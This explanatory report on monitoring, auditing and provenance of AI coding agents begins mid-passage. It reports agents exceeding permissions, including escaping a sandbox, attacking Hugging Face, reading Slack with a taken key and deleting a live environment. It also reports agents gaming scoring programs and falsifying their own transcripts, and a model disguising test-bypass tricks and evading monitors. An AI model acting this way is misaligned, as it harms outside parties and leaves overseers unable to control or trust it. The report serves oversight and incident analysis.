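The result depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. For example, 1,000 of the 10,000 false alerts might come from maintenance work that a manager approved by telephone. Neither monitor would have a record of the call, so the second would flag all 1,000 again, along with 1% of the other 9,000. People would then receive 1,090 false alerts with the 81 real ones, and precision would fall from 45% to 7%. A second copy of the same model with the same information may add very little.

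OpenAI's March figures look much better than this example. There were a thousand alerts in at least 20 million sessions. That is about seven alerts a day, which people can handle. Even if every alert had been false, the false-alarm rate at that level would have been at most 0.005%, or one in 20,000. But the figures don't show how many cases the monitor missed, and a monitor that overlooks most misconduct also raises few alerts.

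OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a newer system with several stages. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

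The system is meant to alert people within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams immediately. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a good default because the agent is stopped in unclear cases. But stopping it could still take an hour, as long as the model in the GitHub case took to escape the sandbox, so the most dangerous actions need a block that works before anyone reads an alert.

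### What happens if the reasoning reveals less?

These monitors get much of their information from the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, warns that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI tested monitoring by having one model do a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about it, such as whether the first had exploited a flaw in its tests. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. Its score is the share of bad cases it catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. For most lengths of reasoning or output, the monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol when it saw only the reasoning or everything. It scored higher on Astra when it saw only the actions.

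The main reason for the decline is that Astra's reasoning is often short and sometimes empty. Most of the difference disappears when Astra and Sol reason at equal length. Astra's wording also contributes. In some tasks it described a trick for passing impossible tests as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol wrote more plainly that it was bypassing a constraint. The improvement on actions is partly misleading, because in one test both models leaked confidential figures and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less skilfully.

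Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions to follow while they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When asked to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a coffee mug, then gave the right answer. The March reply to critics relied on models having little control over their reasoning, which is much less true of Astra.

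OpenAI doesn't know the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a new design in which part of the reasoning isn't in ordinary language, which alarmed some safety researchers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that the original report, in The Information, had caused undue alarm. The system card says OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the design don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but that statement doesn't cover the other declines.

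OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, so the risk may be confined to tasks it can do without writing anything down. The question in the sunlit-desk example was probably one of these, since it asked for a fact. But tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have increased about tenfold.

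In a further test, OpenAI told the models to carry out a harmful side task during normal coding work and keep it hidden. Astra was much better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only the reasoning. A very sensitive monitor built for the test, with access to the whole trajectory, missed almost nothing, but it was designed with little concern for false alarms, which a monitor of millions of sessions has to limit. The system OpenAI uses in practice has to rank its alerts. Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert, which calls the security team, and a lower-priority alert may come too late.

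In its defence, OpenAI says that Astra behaves better, so there is less to catch. In a simulation, it had both Astra and Sol continue 54,218 real coding tasks from its employees. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user asked for an investigation of duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

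The comparison has an important weakness, because OpenAI judged the behaviour in these tasks by reading the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, Astra would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. The tests in which Astra accepted refusals are stronger evidence for OpenAI's view, since they were judged by what Astra did. In both kinds of test, though, Astra may have behaved well because it suspected a test. Its reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Leaving out those cases didn't remove Astra's advantage, but a model that writes less may also mention fewer of its suspicions.

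OpenAI has extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. It is also looking into other methods, including detectors that read a model's internal activity. It says it won't accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models behave well, but it doesn't give a figure for the limit.

A team that uses such agents can't fix their reasoning, but it can rely on it less. The team can keep the live database's password out of the agent's reach, block the database's address, and record every connection on a system that the agent can't change. None of these measures depends on the agent writing down its plans.

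## Can an auditor reconstruct how the software was made?

A monitor runs while the agent works, but many faults are discovered long after the session has ended. Suppose a customer gets $120 back on a $100 payment, six months after the shop released its partial-refund feature. By then the developer remembers little about the change, and the agent has no memory of it. An auditor trying to find out how the fault got in depends on *provenance records*, which are evidence of who or what produced a piece of software, from which inputs and by which steps.

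| The auditor asks | Record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and instructions produced this change? | A label on the change, and the session log | Someone can omit the label or write a false one |
| What did the agent read and run? | The session log | It may be incomplete or, in rare cases, false |
| Which checks ran, and on which version? | Test results that include the version's identifier | The tests may not have covered the fault |
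| Who approved the change? | The review record | The reviewer may not have read the code |
| Did the released program come from this source code? | A signed build statement | Whoever controls the signing key can sign a false one |
| What other code is in the program? | A list of components | It may leave some out |

### Following one change

An auditor usually connects these records using *hashes*, which are short strings that a program computes from files. Changing one character of a file changes its hash, and with a good method nobody can find a second file with the same hash. Git, the tool most projects use to store code, identifies each commit (a saved version of the project) by a hash of its files, its description and the commit before it.

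The auditor can start from the program that made the $120 refund and work backwards:

1. The production server runs a program whose hash begins with c41e.
2. According to a signed statement, the shop's build service made c41e from commit b7d0.
3. The component list for c41e has 38 libraries, including the one that contacts the payment company.
4. The review record shows that the person responsible for refund rules approved b7d0.
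5. The test record shows 214 passing tests, but on commit 8f3a.
6. A label on b7d0 gives the name of the agent, the exact version of the model and a session number.
7. The log of that session contains the developer's request, the configuration file, the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. After the tests passed on 8f3a, the agent changed one more line and saved the result as b7d0.

The auditor has found that nobody tested the released version, and can run the 214 tests on b7d0 to see whether the last line mattered. The log also shows that the agent opened the old refund check but never opened the code that stores earlier refunds. That probably explains the fault, and the auditor couldn't have learned this from the finished code alone.

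Two commits can have different identifiers even when their files are the same. Many projects combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, and the combined commit gets a new identifier. The auditor then has to compare the files to tell whether the code changed.

Without the log, the shop couldn't recover this history by giving the agent the same request again. The model might write different code, and the model's maker may have replaced it since. The auditor would have to search every session from that month for the right one if the log had no label.

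### Build statements and component lists

The link between source code and a released program is easy to overlook. A reviewer reads the source code, but customers use the program that a build service makes from it, and someone could change that program before it reaches them.

*in-toto* is an open framework for recording the steps in making a piece of software. Whoever carries out a step signs a list of its input and output files, with their hashes. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. A program then checks that the right party signed every step and that the files from one step entered the next unchanged. If someone swaps a file between testing and packaging, the hashes no longer match.

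*SLSA*, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of standards that includes a format for build statements. A simplified statement for the refund service might look like this:

```
program:     refund-service, hash c41e...
source:      commit b7d0...
build steps: build.yml, from the same commit
inputs:      payment-library 4.2, hash 77ab...
built by:    the shop's build service
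signature:   made with the build service's key
```

SLSA also grades how hard it would be to forge such a statement. At build level 1, a statement exists but may have no signature. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds separate from one another and to keep the signing key away from the build steps. Protecting the key matters when agents write code, because an agent often has permission to edit the build steps. If those steps could reach the key, the agent could use it to sign false statements.

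The component list, called a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), names the libraries and other parts in a program, usually with their versions and suppliers. If someone discovers a security hole in version 4.2 of the payment library, the shop can search its SBOMs and within seconds find every program that includes that version. An SBOM doesn't show whether a component is safe, or whether the program ever uses the faulty part of it.

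### What does a signature prove?

A signature is a value that someone computes from a statement with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone with access to the secret key signed the statement, and nobody has altered it since.

The statement can still be false. A developer can sign a commit with a label that names the wrong model, and the signature will be valid. The code can also be wrong. For example, the service that refunds $120 on a $100 payment could have a valid signature at every step from commit to release.

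Keys can also be stolen. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face describes how OpenAI's agents obtained a key that a shared store of software packages used to sign access passes. The agents then made their own administrator passes, which the store accepted. In the same month, an agent got the store to save the agent's program under a trusted program's name. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the substitute, but a system that fetched the program by name could have. A system that also checked the hash would have rejected it.

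The shop can get stronger evidence by building the program twice. If a separate build service with its own key also gets the hash c41e from commit b7d0, an intruder would have had to corrupt both services in the same way to fake the result. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives exactly the same file. Many builds aren't, often because they include the current time.

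### Can a log show that the work was finished?

Session logs cover what happened before the commit. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026), two researchers at Intel, tested how much an auditor could establish from these logs. They built a prototype that turns a coding agent's logs into a compact record and ran it on 45 sessions from Khan's computer. The sessions ran from April to October 2026 and contained 102,233 log records and 20,577 uses of tools such as the command line. The researchers therefore tested their own system, and only on Khan's own work.

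They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human message to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes. In each of these, the prototype looked for a check after the last edit, such as running a test, building the program or opening the changed page in a browser. It found none in 224 (25.1%).

Khan then read a random sample of 30 episodes from each group. The prototype was right about 25 of the 30 it had labelled unchecked, and about 29 of the 30 it had labelled checked. The corrected estimate adds the unchecked episodes from both groups:

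0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30 ≈ 0.234

About 23% of the code-editing episodes ended without a check, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 36%. The first version of the prototype gave a figure of 42% because it didn't recognise many of the ways the agent checked its work. Formal tests made up 4.5% of the checks, so an auditor who searched the logs only for test results would have missed most of them.

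The agent's own statements about finished work were less reliable. It marked 322 items on its to-do list "completed" after editing files for them. For 186 of these (57.8%), the log contained no check between the last edit and the change of status. If an agent at the shop edited the refund function, tested it, changed how the function rounds cents and then marked the item complete, the item would count as unproved because the test ran before the last edit.

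| The prototype could establish | It could not establish |
|---|---|
| Whether some check ran after the last edit | Whether the check passed |
| Whether an edit succeeded (40 of 3,548 didn't) | Whether the edited code was correct |
| Which session last changed a file that another one read | Whether the file had exactly the same contents |
| Whether the agent marked an item complete | Whether the developer had tested it by hand |

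The study therefore counts a failed test as a check, which makes the 23% look better than it should, but it also leaves out tests that the developer ran outside the agent, which has the opposite effect. The rates may also be quite different for other people and agents. Khan and Kumar K S cite another study, AgentLens, which found missing checks or related problems in 10.7% of successful runs on a benchmark, so the problem isn't confined to one computer.

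Sessions also depended on one another. In 24 pairs of sessions in the logs, one session had read a file that the other had changed, typically 8.8 days earlier. A common shortcut links sessions only if one starts within ten minutes of the other's end, and it found six of these pairs. An auditor who examines only the session that produced a commit could therefore miss a mistake that entered the project a week earlier. The researchers claim that tracing files finds all 24 pairs, but this is circular because they identified the pairs by tracing files.

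To protect the record from later changes, the prototype links its entries in a *hash chain*. If eᵢ is an entry and hᵢ its hash, then:

hᵢ = hash of (hᵢ₋₁ and eᵢ)

Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry makes every later hash wrong. When the researchers altered one of the 42,398 entries, the prototype detected the change. However, someone who controls the whole file could change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. The shop can detect this by copying the latest hash to a separate system every day, because the recomputed hashes would no longer match the copies.

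### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

The largest public attempt to reconstruct agents' behaviour from logs followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a security test they were supposed to complete alone and without internet access. Many found a way to message each other and get online, and together they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
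|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get internet access without permission. Around this time an OpenAI team sees one doing so and exchanging messages |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but the on-call responders advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have gained administrator control of the package store |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
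| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI took about nine days from the first break-in to discover that its agents were probably responsible. It acknowledges that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response. Staff had seen the message board in June, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't realise what it meant. The logs existed, but nobody with the authority to stop the test understood them.

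Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to sort its security alerts and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A later account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives the final count as about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs that an agent had left on an outside computer and matched them with its own systems' logs.

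The two companies found the connection by comparing records. OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. The name of OpenAI's package store also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Neither company could have established the connection as firmly from its own logs alone.

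OpenAI then invited outside investigators from METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They could ask for more data and question researchers at the company, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model responsible for most of the attack.

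They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task.

The first set of about 285 transcripts would have supported weaker conclusions because OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, which is a poor way to find out what the other agents did. After the investigators raised this problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set.

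The investigators then tested how complete the new set was by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The shop could run the same test by picking 50 merged changes at random and trying to find the session that produced each one.

Several things remained uncertain. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. Some agents had exchanged files in places that the copy of the message board didn't cover.

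Nobody could read all the material either, because most transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Its analyses ran to more than a thousand pages and contained mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't notice for a while. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding commit message. The model's summary didn't make clear that the message was deceptive. An auditor who relies on AI summaries should therefore read the original records behind the most important findings.

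### What if the log is false?

The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts, so many looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made the record of a command differ from what happened. One shows a command that prints the word REAL, followed by a result the command could not have produced.

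All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious experiments, and the transcripts still showed the preparations for them. But their automated search missed some cases they knew about, and a more careful falsification would have been harder to find. They saw no sign that an agent had managed to erase earlier entries, though they couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI's more reassuring report, published the same day, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, unless its monitors use different logs. The report doesn't explain the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues give specific examples, so their finding is the safer one for an auditor to plan around.

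The best protection is a second record that the agent can't access. If an agent at the shop disguised a command that opened the live payment database, the database's log would still show the time and address of the connection, and an auditor could compare that log with the agent's transcript. Hugging Face's reconstruction is more convincing than a transcript alone because it combines logs from computers that different organisations controlled.

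The company under investigation also decides which records an auditor sees. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, agreed its seven questions with the investigators and could remove any information that wasn't public. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and they report that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what they note in the text. But they admit that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

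A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* at the forum LessWrong found OpenAI's terms far too restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that the law require such access after serious incidents. The investigation's main gap supports this view. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's remedies will work. Both subjects were outside the scope that METR and OpenAI agreed.

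### Which records does the law require?

The most important law here is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, duties to report security problems began on 11 September 2026, and the full Act applies from 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer must now report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security, once it becomes aware of them. The report goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026). The first deadline is 24 hours, according to the title of Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). The duty also covers products that were already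 on the market and, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, products the manufacturer no longer supports.

These reporting rules don't tell a company how to keep its build records, but 24 hours is very little time for a company that doesn't know which of its products contain a faulty library. From December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM that covers at least the top-level components, so a library that the payment library itself uses might not appear. Manufacturers must also keep technical documentation for at least ten years or for as long as they support the product, whichever is longer.

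The shop's refund service probably falls outside the Act, because the shop runs it for its own business and doesn't sell it. The Act would apply if the shop sold the program to other shops in the EU, but even then it wouldn't require the shop to keep the agent's session logs or record which model wrote the code. The EU's AI Act does require automatic logs, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some hiring systems. An ordinary coding agent usually isn't high-risk, so most companies can choose whether to keep session logs.

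### How much should a company keep?

Saving storage space is a weak reason to delete logs. The 45 sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied took up 76 megabytes, so a thousand similar developers would produce about 76 gigabytes in five months, which fits on a laptop. Agents that run for days would produce far more, but storing text still costs little compared with running the agents.

The secrets in session logs are a better reason for caution. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 log records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these records were messages from the developer. The rest were the agent's own messages and commands, because it repeated secrets it had come across. A full archive of session logs would therefore be valuable to a thief. The logs in Hugging Face's investigation also contained stolen credentials, and one advantage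 of analysing the attack with a model on its own computers was that these credentials never left the company.

Session logs also show when the people using agents work, what they don't understand and how often they ask for help. The logs may include customers' names too, if an agent opens real data. Developers who expect their managers to read every message may move their questions to a tool that keeps no log, which would leave the auditor with less evidence.

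The Soei prototype avoids these problems by storing almost no content. It records that the agent edited a file or ran a check, but not the messages, the commands or their results. This reduces the record to 15 megabytes, and the researchers found no secrets in it. But an auditor could tell only whether someone had checked the refund code, not why the code was wrong, what the developer had asked for, or whether a command had opened the live database.

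A company can keep a small permanent record of the order of events and a hash of each full log, and store the full logs in encrypted storage that only a few people can open, and only for a stated reason. An auditor who later needs a log can check it against its hash to see whether anyone has changed it. Before storing anything, the company should replace each secret with a description of what it was. If a program replaces every password with the word "removed", the auditor can't tell whether the agent used the test password or the live one. A label such as "live database password" tells the auditor which one it was without revealing the password.

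The full logs also need a deletion date, which should depend on how long a fault might stay hidden. If the shop deletes them after 30 days, an auditor investigating the $120 refund six months later will have the label on the commit but not the matching log. The shop could reasonably keep logs of sessions that changed payment code for several years and delete logs of those that changed a help page after a month.

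## How is AI-written software monitored after release?

An auditor can trace the $120 refund to an agent's session only after somebody notices it, which took six months in the last example. Monitoring the released program should shorten that wait. The methods are older than coding agents and work the same way on human-written code, but a team depends on them more when few people have read the code.

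### From the first request to a rollback

Suppose the shop is ready to release the version with partial refunds. Its release system could work like this:

1. It starts a canary release, with 1% of the refund requests going to the new version and the rest to the old one.
2. Both versions write *logs*, which are records of single events. An entry might give the time, the payment, the amount, the decision and the version of the program.
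3. Another program turns these events into *metrics*, which are numbers tracked over time, such as the share of requests that end in an error or the total paid out per hour.
4. The release system compares the metrics of the two versions. If the new one is clearly worse, the system sends every request back to the old one. This is an automatic rollback.
5. Engineers look for the cause using *traces*. A trace follows one request through all the services it touches and gives the time each step took. It might show that the refund service waited 30 seconds for the payment company, gave up and sent the same refund again.
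6. If the new version does well, its share of the requests rises to 10%, then 50%, then 100%, with a fresh comparison at each stage.

Rolling back a large system can be slow. After a faulty configuration disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud, Microsoft blocked further changes and restored the "last known good" configuration in phases, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. The restoration began at 17:40, and Microsoft declared the outage over more than six hours later, shortly after midnight.

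A rollback also restores only the program. It doesn't recover money that the new version has paid out, and it can cause new faults if the two versions store data differently. For example, the old refund service might record only whether a payment has been refunded, not how much. After a rollback, a $100 payment with $60 already refunded could appear unrefunded, and the old version would pay the full $100. The shop should test for this problem before the release. Even so, returning to a known version is usually safer than letting an agent repair the live service, because an automatic repair can also do harm.

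### What can a canary detect?

Suppose 0.1% of requests to the old version end in an error, and the new version doubles this to 0.2%. In a canary with 100,000 requests, the shop would expect about 200 errors instead of 100. A count of 100 typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 100) by chance, so the increase would be easy to detect.

Smaller canaries are much less reliable. In this table, the shop has set each threshold so that a sound version would trigger a rollback at most 5% of the time:

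| Requests in the canary | Errors expected at 0.1% | Errors expected at 0.2% | Roll back at | Chance of catching the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 200 | 118 errors | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 errors | 84% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 errors | 14% |

Coding agents can move a team to a lower row of this table by speeding up its releases. A speaker from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, said at its re:Invent 2026 conference that dozens of teams now release code at least ten times faster than in 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2*. If a team releases ten times as often and its customers make no more requests than before, each version gets a tenth of the traffic before the next one replaces it. The team can release several changes together or accept weaker evidence about each one.

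Rare faults escape even a large canary. If a fault strikes once in a million requests, the chance that it never appears in 100,000 is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.905

There is about a 90% chance that the canary contains no cases. If one does occur, it adds one error to the usual hundred, which nobody would notice. In 10 million requests after the full release, the shop would expect about ten cases.

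Many serious faults also produce no errors. When the faulty service refunds a second $60 on a $100 payment, it reports success. A canary that compares only error rates and response times would pass this version however long it ran. The shop would also need to compare business figures, such as the share of payments where refunds exceed the amount paid.

Some faults cause failures only under conditions that arise later. Microsoft's email service was unavailable for nearly a day in November 2026. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that Microsoft blamed two bugs in its network software, one that had gone undetected for three months and one that had appeared the day before. A canary release of the change that introduced the older bug might have shown no problems for weeks.

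### Checking a rule while the service runs

*Runtime verification* checks events from a running program against a stated property. A single event that violates the property is enough to raise an alert, whereas a canary needs many failures.

Suppose a customer paid $600 and two support workers each submit a $400 refund at the same moment:

| Step | First request | Second request | Total stored in the database |
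|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the total, $0 | | $0 |
| 2 | | Reads the total, $0 | $0 |
| 3 | Allows the refund, since 0 + 400 ≤ 600 | Allows the refund, since 0 + 400 ≤ 600 | $0 |
| 4 | Pays $400 and saves 0 + 400 | | $400 |
| 5 | | Pays $400 and saves 0 + 400 | $400 |

Each refund passes the check on its own, but together they return $800 on a $600 payment. This is a *race condition*, a fault that depends on the timing of events. Ordinary tests rarely find it because they send one request at a time. The proof of the refund function doesn't rule it out either, because it covers only requests that run one after another.

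A monitor can catch it by adding up the payouts itself:

```
when a refund is paid:
  total[payment] := total[payment] + amount
  if total[payment] > paid[payment]:
    raise an alert
```

The first payout brings the monitor's total to $400 and the second brings it to $800, which is above $600, so the monitor raises an alert. The payment company's list of completed payouts is a better source for the monitor than the refund service's own total, which is $400 after both refunds and would not trigger an alert. The list may include the same payout twice after a network fault, so the monitor has to recognise duplicates by their reference numbers.

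This monitor detects the second payout after the money has gone. To prevent the second payout, the shop could put the check between the refund service and the payment company, and process requests for the same payment one at a time. If the check handled both requests at once, it could have the same race condition.

Tools can also search for such faults before release. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an AWS technique that combines AI agents with automated reasoning to find bugs that leading models miss. An agent writes a formal description of what the code should do and tries to check the code against it. When the agent suspects a bug, it writes a test to demonstrate the bug and proposes a fix. According to MarketBeat, Brooker said the tool had found nearly 800 reproducible bugs in 22 open-source databases and storage systems. AWS developed and ran the tool itself, and the count doesn't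 show how many bugs the tool missed.

### Why does "eventually" need a deadline?

The limit on refunds is a rule that something bad must never happen, so the monitor can detect a violation as soon as the total is too high. Other rules require that something good eventually happens. For example, the shop might want every approved refund to reach the customer.

A monitor could never report a violation of the rule that a refund must eventually arrive. It has only a finite record of events, and a refund that is missing after three days, or even a year, might still arrive later. A service that silently lost half its refunds would therefore never trigger an alert under this rule.

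With a deadline, the rule becomes one that a monitor can enforce:

time of payout ≤ time of approval + 5 days

The monitor starts a timer when the service approves a refund and cancels it when the payout arrives. If the timer runs out first, the monitor raises an alert. It needs a clock as well as the stream of events because it has to detect a missing event.

Whoever chooses the deadline has to balance false alarms against delay. If the shop approves 10,000 refunds a day and 0.1% of them take more than five days for harmless reasons, a five-day deadline gives staff ten false alarms a day. A ten-day deadline would produce fewer, but customers whose refunds were lost would wait twice as long before anybody looked. A missing event can also mean that the refund went through but the log failed to record it, so staff should check with the payment company before paying again.

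### What happened at Amazon?

Amazon's outages of late 2025 and 2026 are the best-known cases in which people blamed AI coding tools for failures in production. AI tools probably didn't cause the largest, an AWS outage of about 15 hours in October 2025 that took many customers' apps and websites offline. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, explains that a race condition in automated software erased the network address of DynamoDB, a widely used database service, in one region. Nothing in the published cause suggests that AI wrote the software.

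The dispute over AI began with a smaller outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that customers use to examine their AWS costs. According to a later Financial Times story, copied on SoylentNews, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours.

Amazon replied that the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool. The newspaper had included much of this defence in its original story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. In it, Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said AI tools got the same permissions as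 their users and nobody else had to approve the change.

These accounts are compatible, because the outage required both the excessive permissions and the agent's choice to delete the environment. A person with the same permissions could have done the same, but few engineers would choose to do that to a live system. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production, which is a sensible remedy for either cause. A canary release probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent acted directly on the live system.

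The second dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to a faulty code deployment.

| Question | News reports | Amazon's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute? | An internal note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents | Only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool |
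| Did AI write the faulty code? | The Financial Times's initial report suggested it had, according to Amazon | No, in none of the incidents |
| Did someone remove the reference to AI? | Yes, before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions | Its published statement doesn't address this |
| Do junior engineers now need senior approval for AI-assisted changes? | Yes, according to the Financial Times | No |

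In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says in the same statement that the cause "was unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user's error spread too far. The explanation about its systems is plausible, but it is hard to accept that the cause was unrelated to AI, since the engineer was following the tool's advice.

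Amazon's denial covers incidents from about a week, while the internal note described a trend that began in the third quarter of 2025. AI-assisted changes could therefore have contributed to the longer trend even if none of the March failures came from AI-written code. Job cuts are another possible cause. Several engineers told the Financial Times that they were handling more urgent incidents because of layoffs, which Amazon disputes.

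Accounts agree more that Amazon tightened its controls. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the store. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" under which engineers had to document changes before deployment. If these rules apply to every change in critical systems, they are consistent with Amazon's denial that it set new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

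Public accounts of the six-hour outage leave out much of what an outside auditor would want to know. A canary and a rollback should contain a bad deployment, so an outage that long suggests that the canary missed the fault, that the rollback was slow, or that the change had done damage a rollback couldn't undo. Amazon didn't say in its statement which of these happened.

In October 2026, Amazon also addressed its engineers' incentives in a memo. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) advises teams to judge engineers by long-term outcomes. Terkowitz calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes deeply flawed and warns against using them as targets, though they have so far correlated well with the results Amazon wants. Terkowitz also acknowledges that long-term outcomes arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends,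 which is a large part of why it is hard to measure whether AI-written code causes more outages.

### What counts as an AI-related outage?

People who blame AI for an outage can mean several different things:

| What AI did | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrote the code that failed | None of the March incidents, according to Amazon |
| Took the action that caused the failure | Kiro in December 2025, according to the Financial Times |
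| Gave advice that an engineer followed | One of the incidents at Amazon in March 2026 |
| Found a weakness that people then patched in a hurry | The outage of a classified US network in November 2026, according to the director of national intelligence |

The case in the last row may become common. Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and several US agencies all had failures within about a week that November. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that Microsoft said its outage did not come from AI or agents. But AI tools had recently helped find serious weaknesses in PHP, a language behind many websites, and the director, Jay Clayton, said some systems failed to restart after people patched them. AI can contribute to an outage this way without writing any of the code.

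In TechRadar's *Your cloud vendors are shipping AI-generated code. More outages are coming*, a co-founder of the software company APIContext argues that AI-generated code is making cloud outages more frequent and severe. The examples include the October 2025 AWS outage and a failure at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that began with a change to database permissions. The article concedes that nobody classed the Cloudflare failure as an AI coding problem. These cases show how a small change can take down a large service, but they are not evidence about AI-written code in particular.

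### How often does AI-written code cause incidents?

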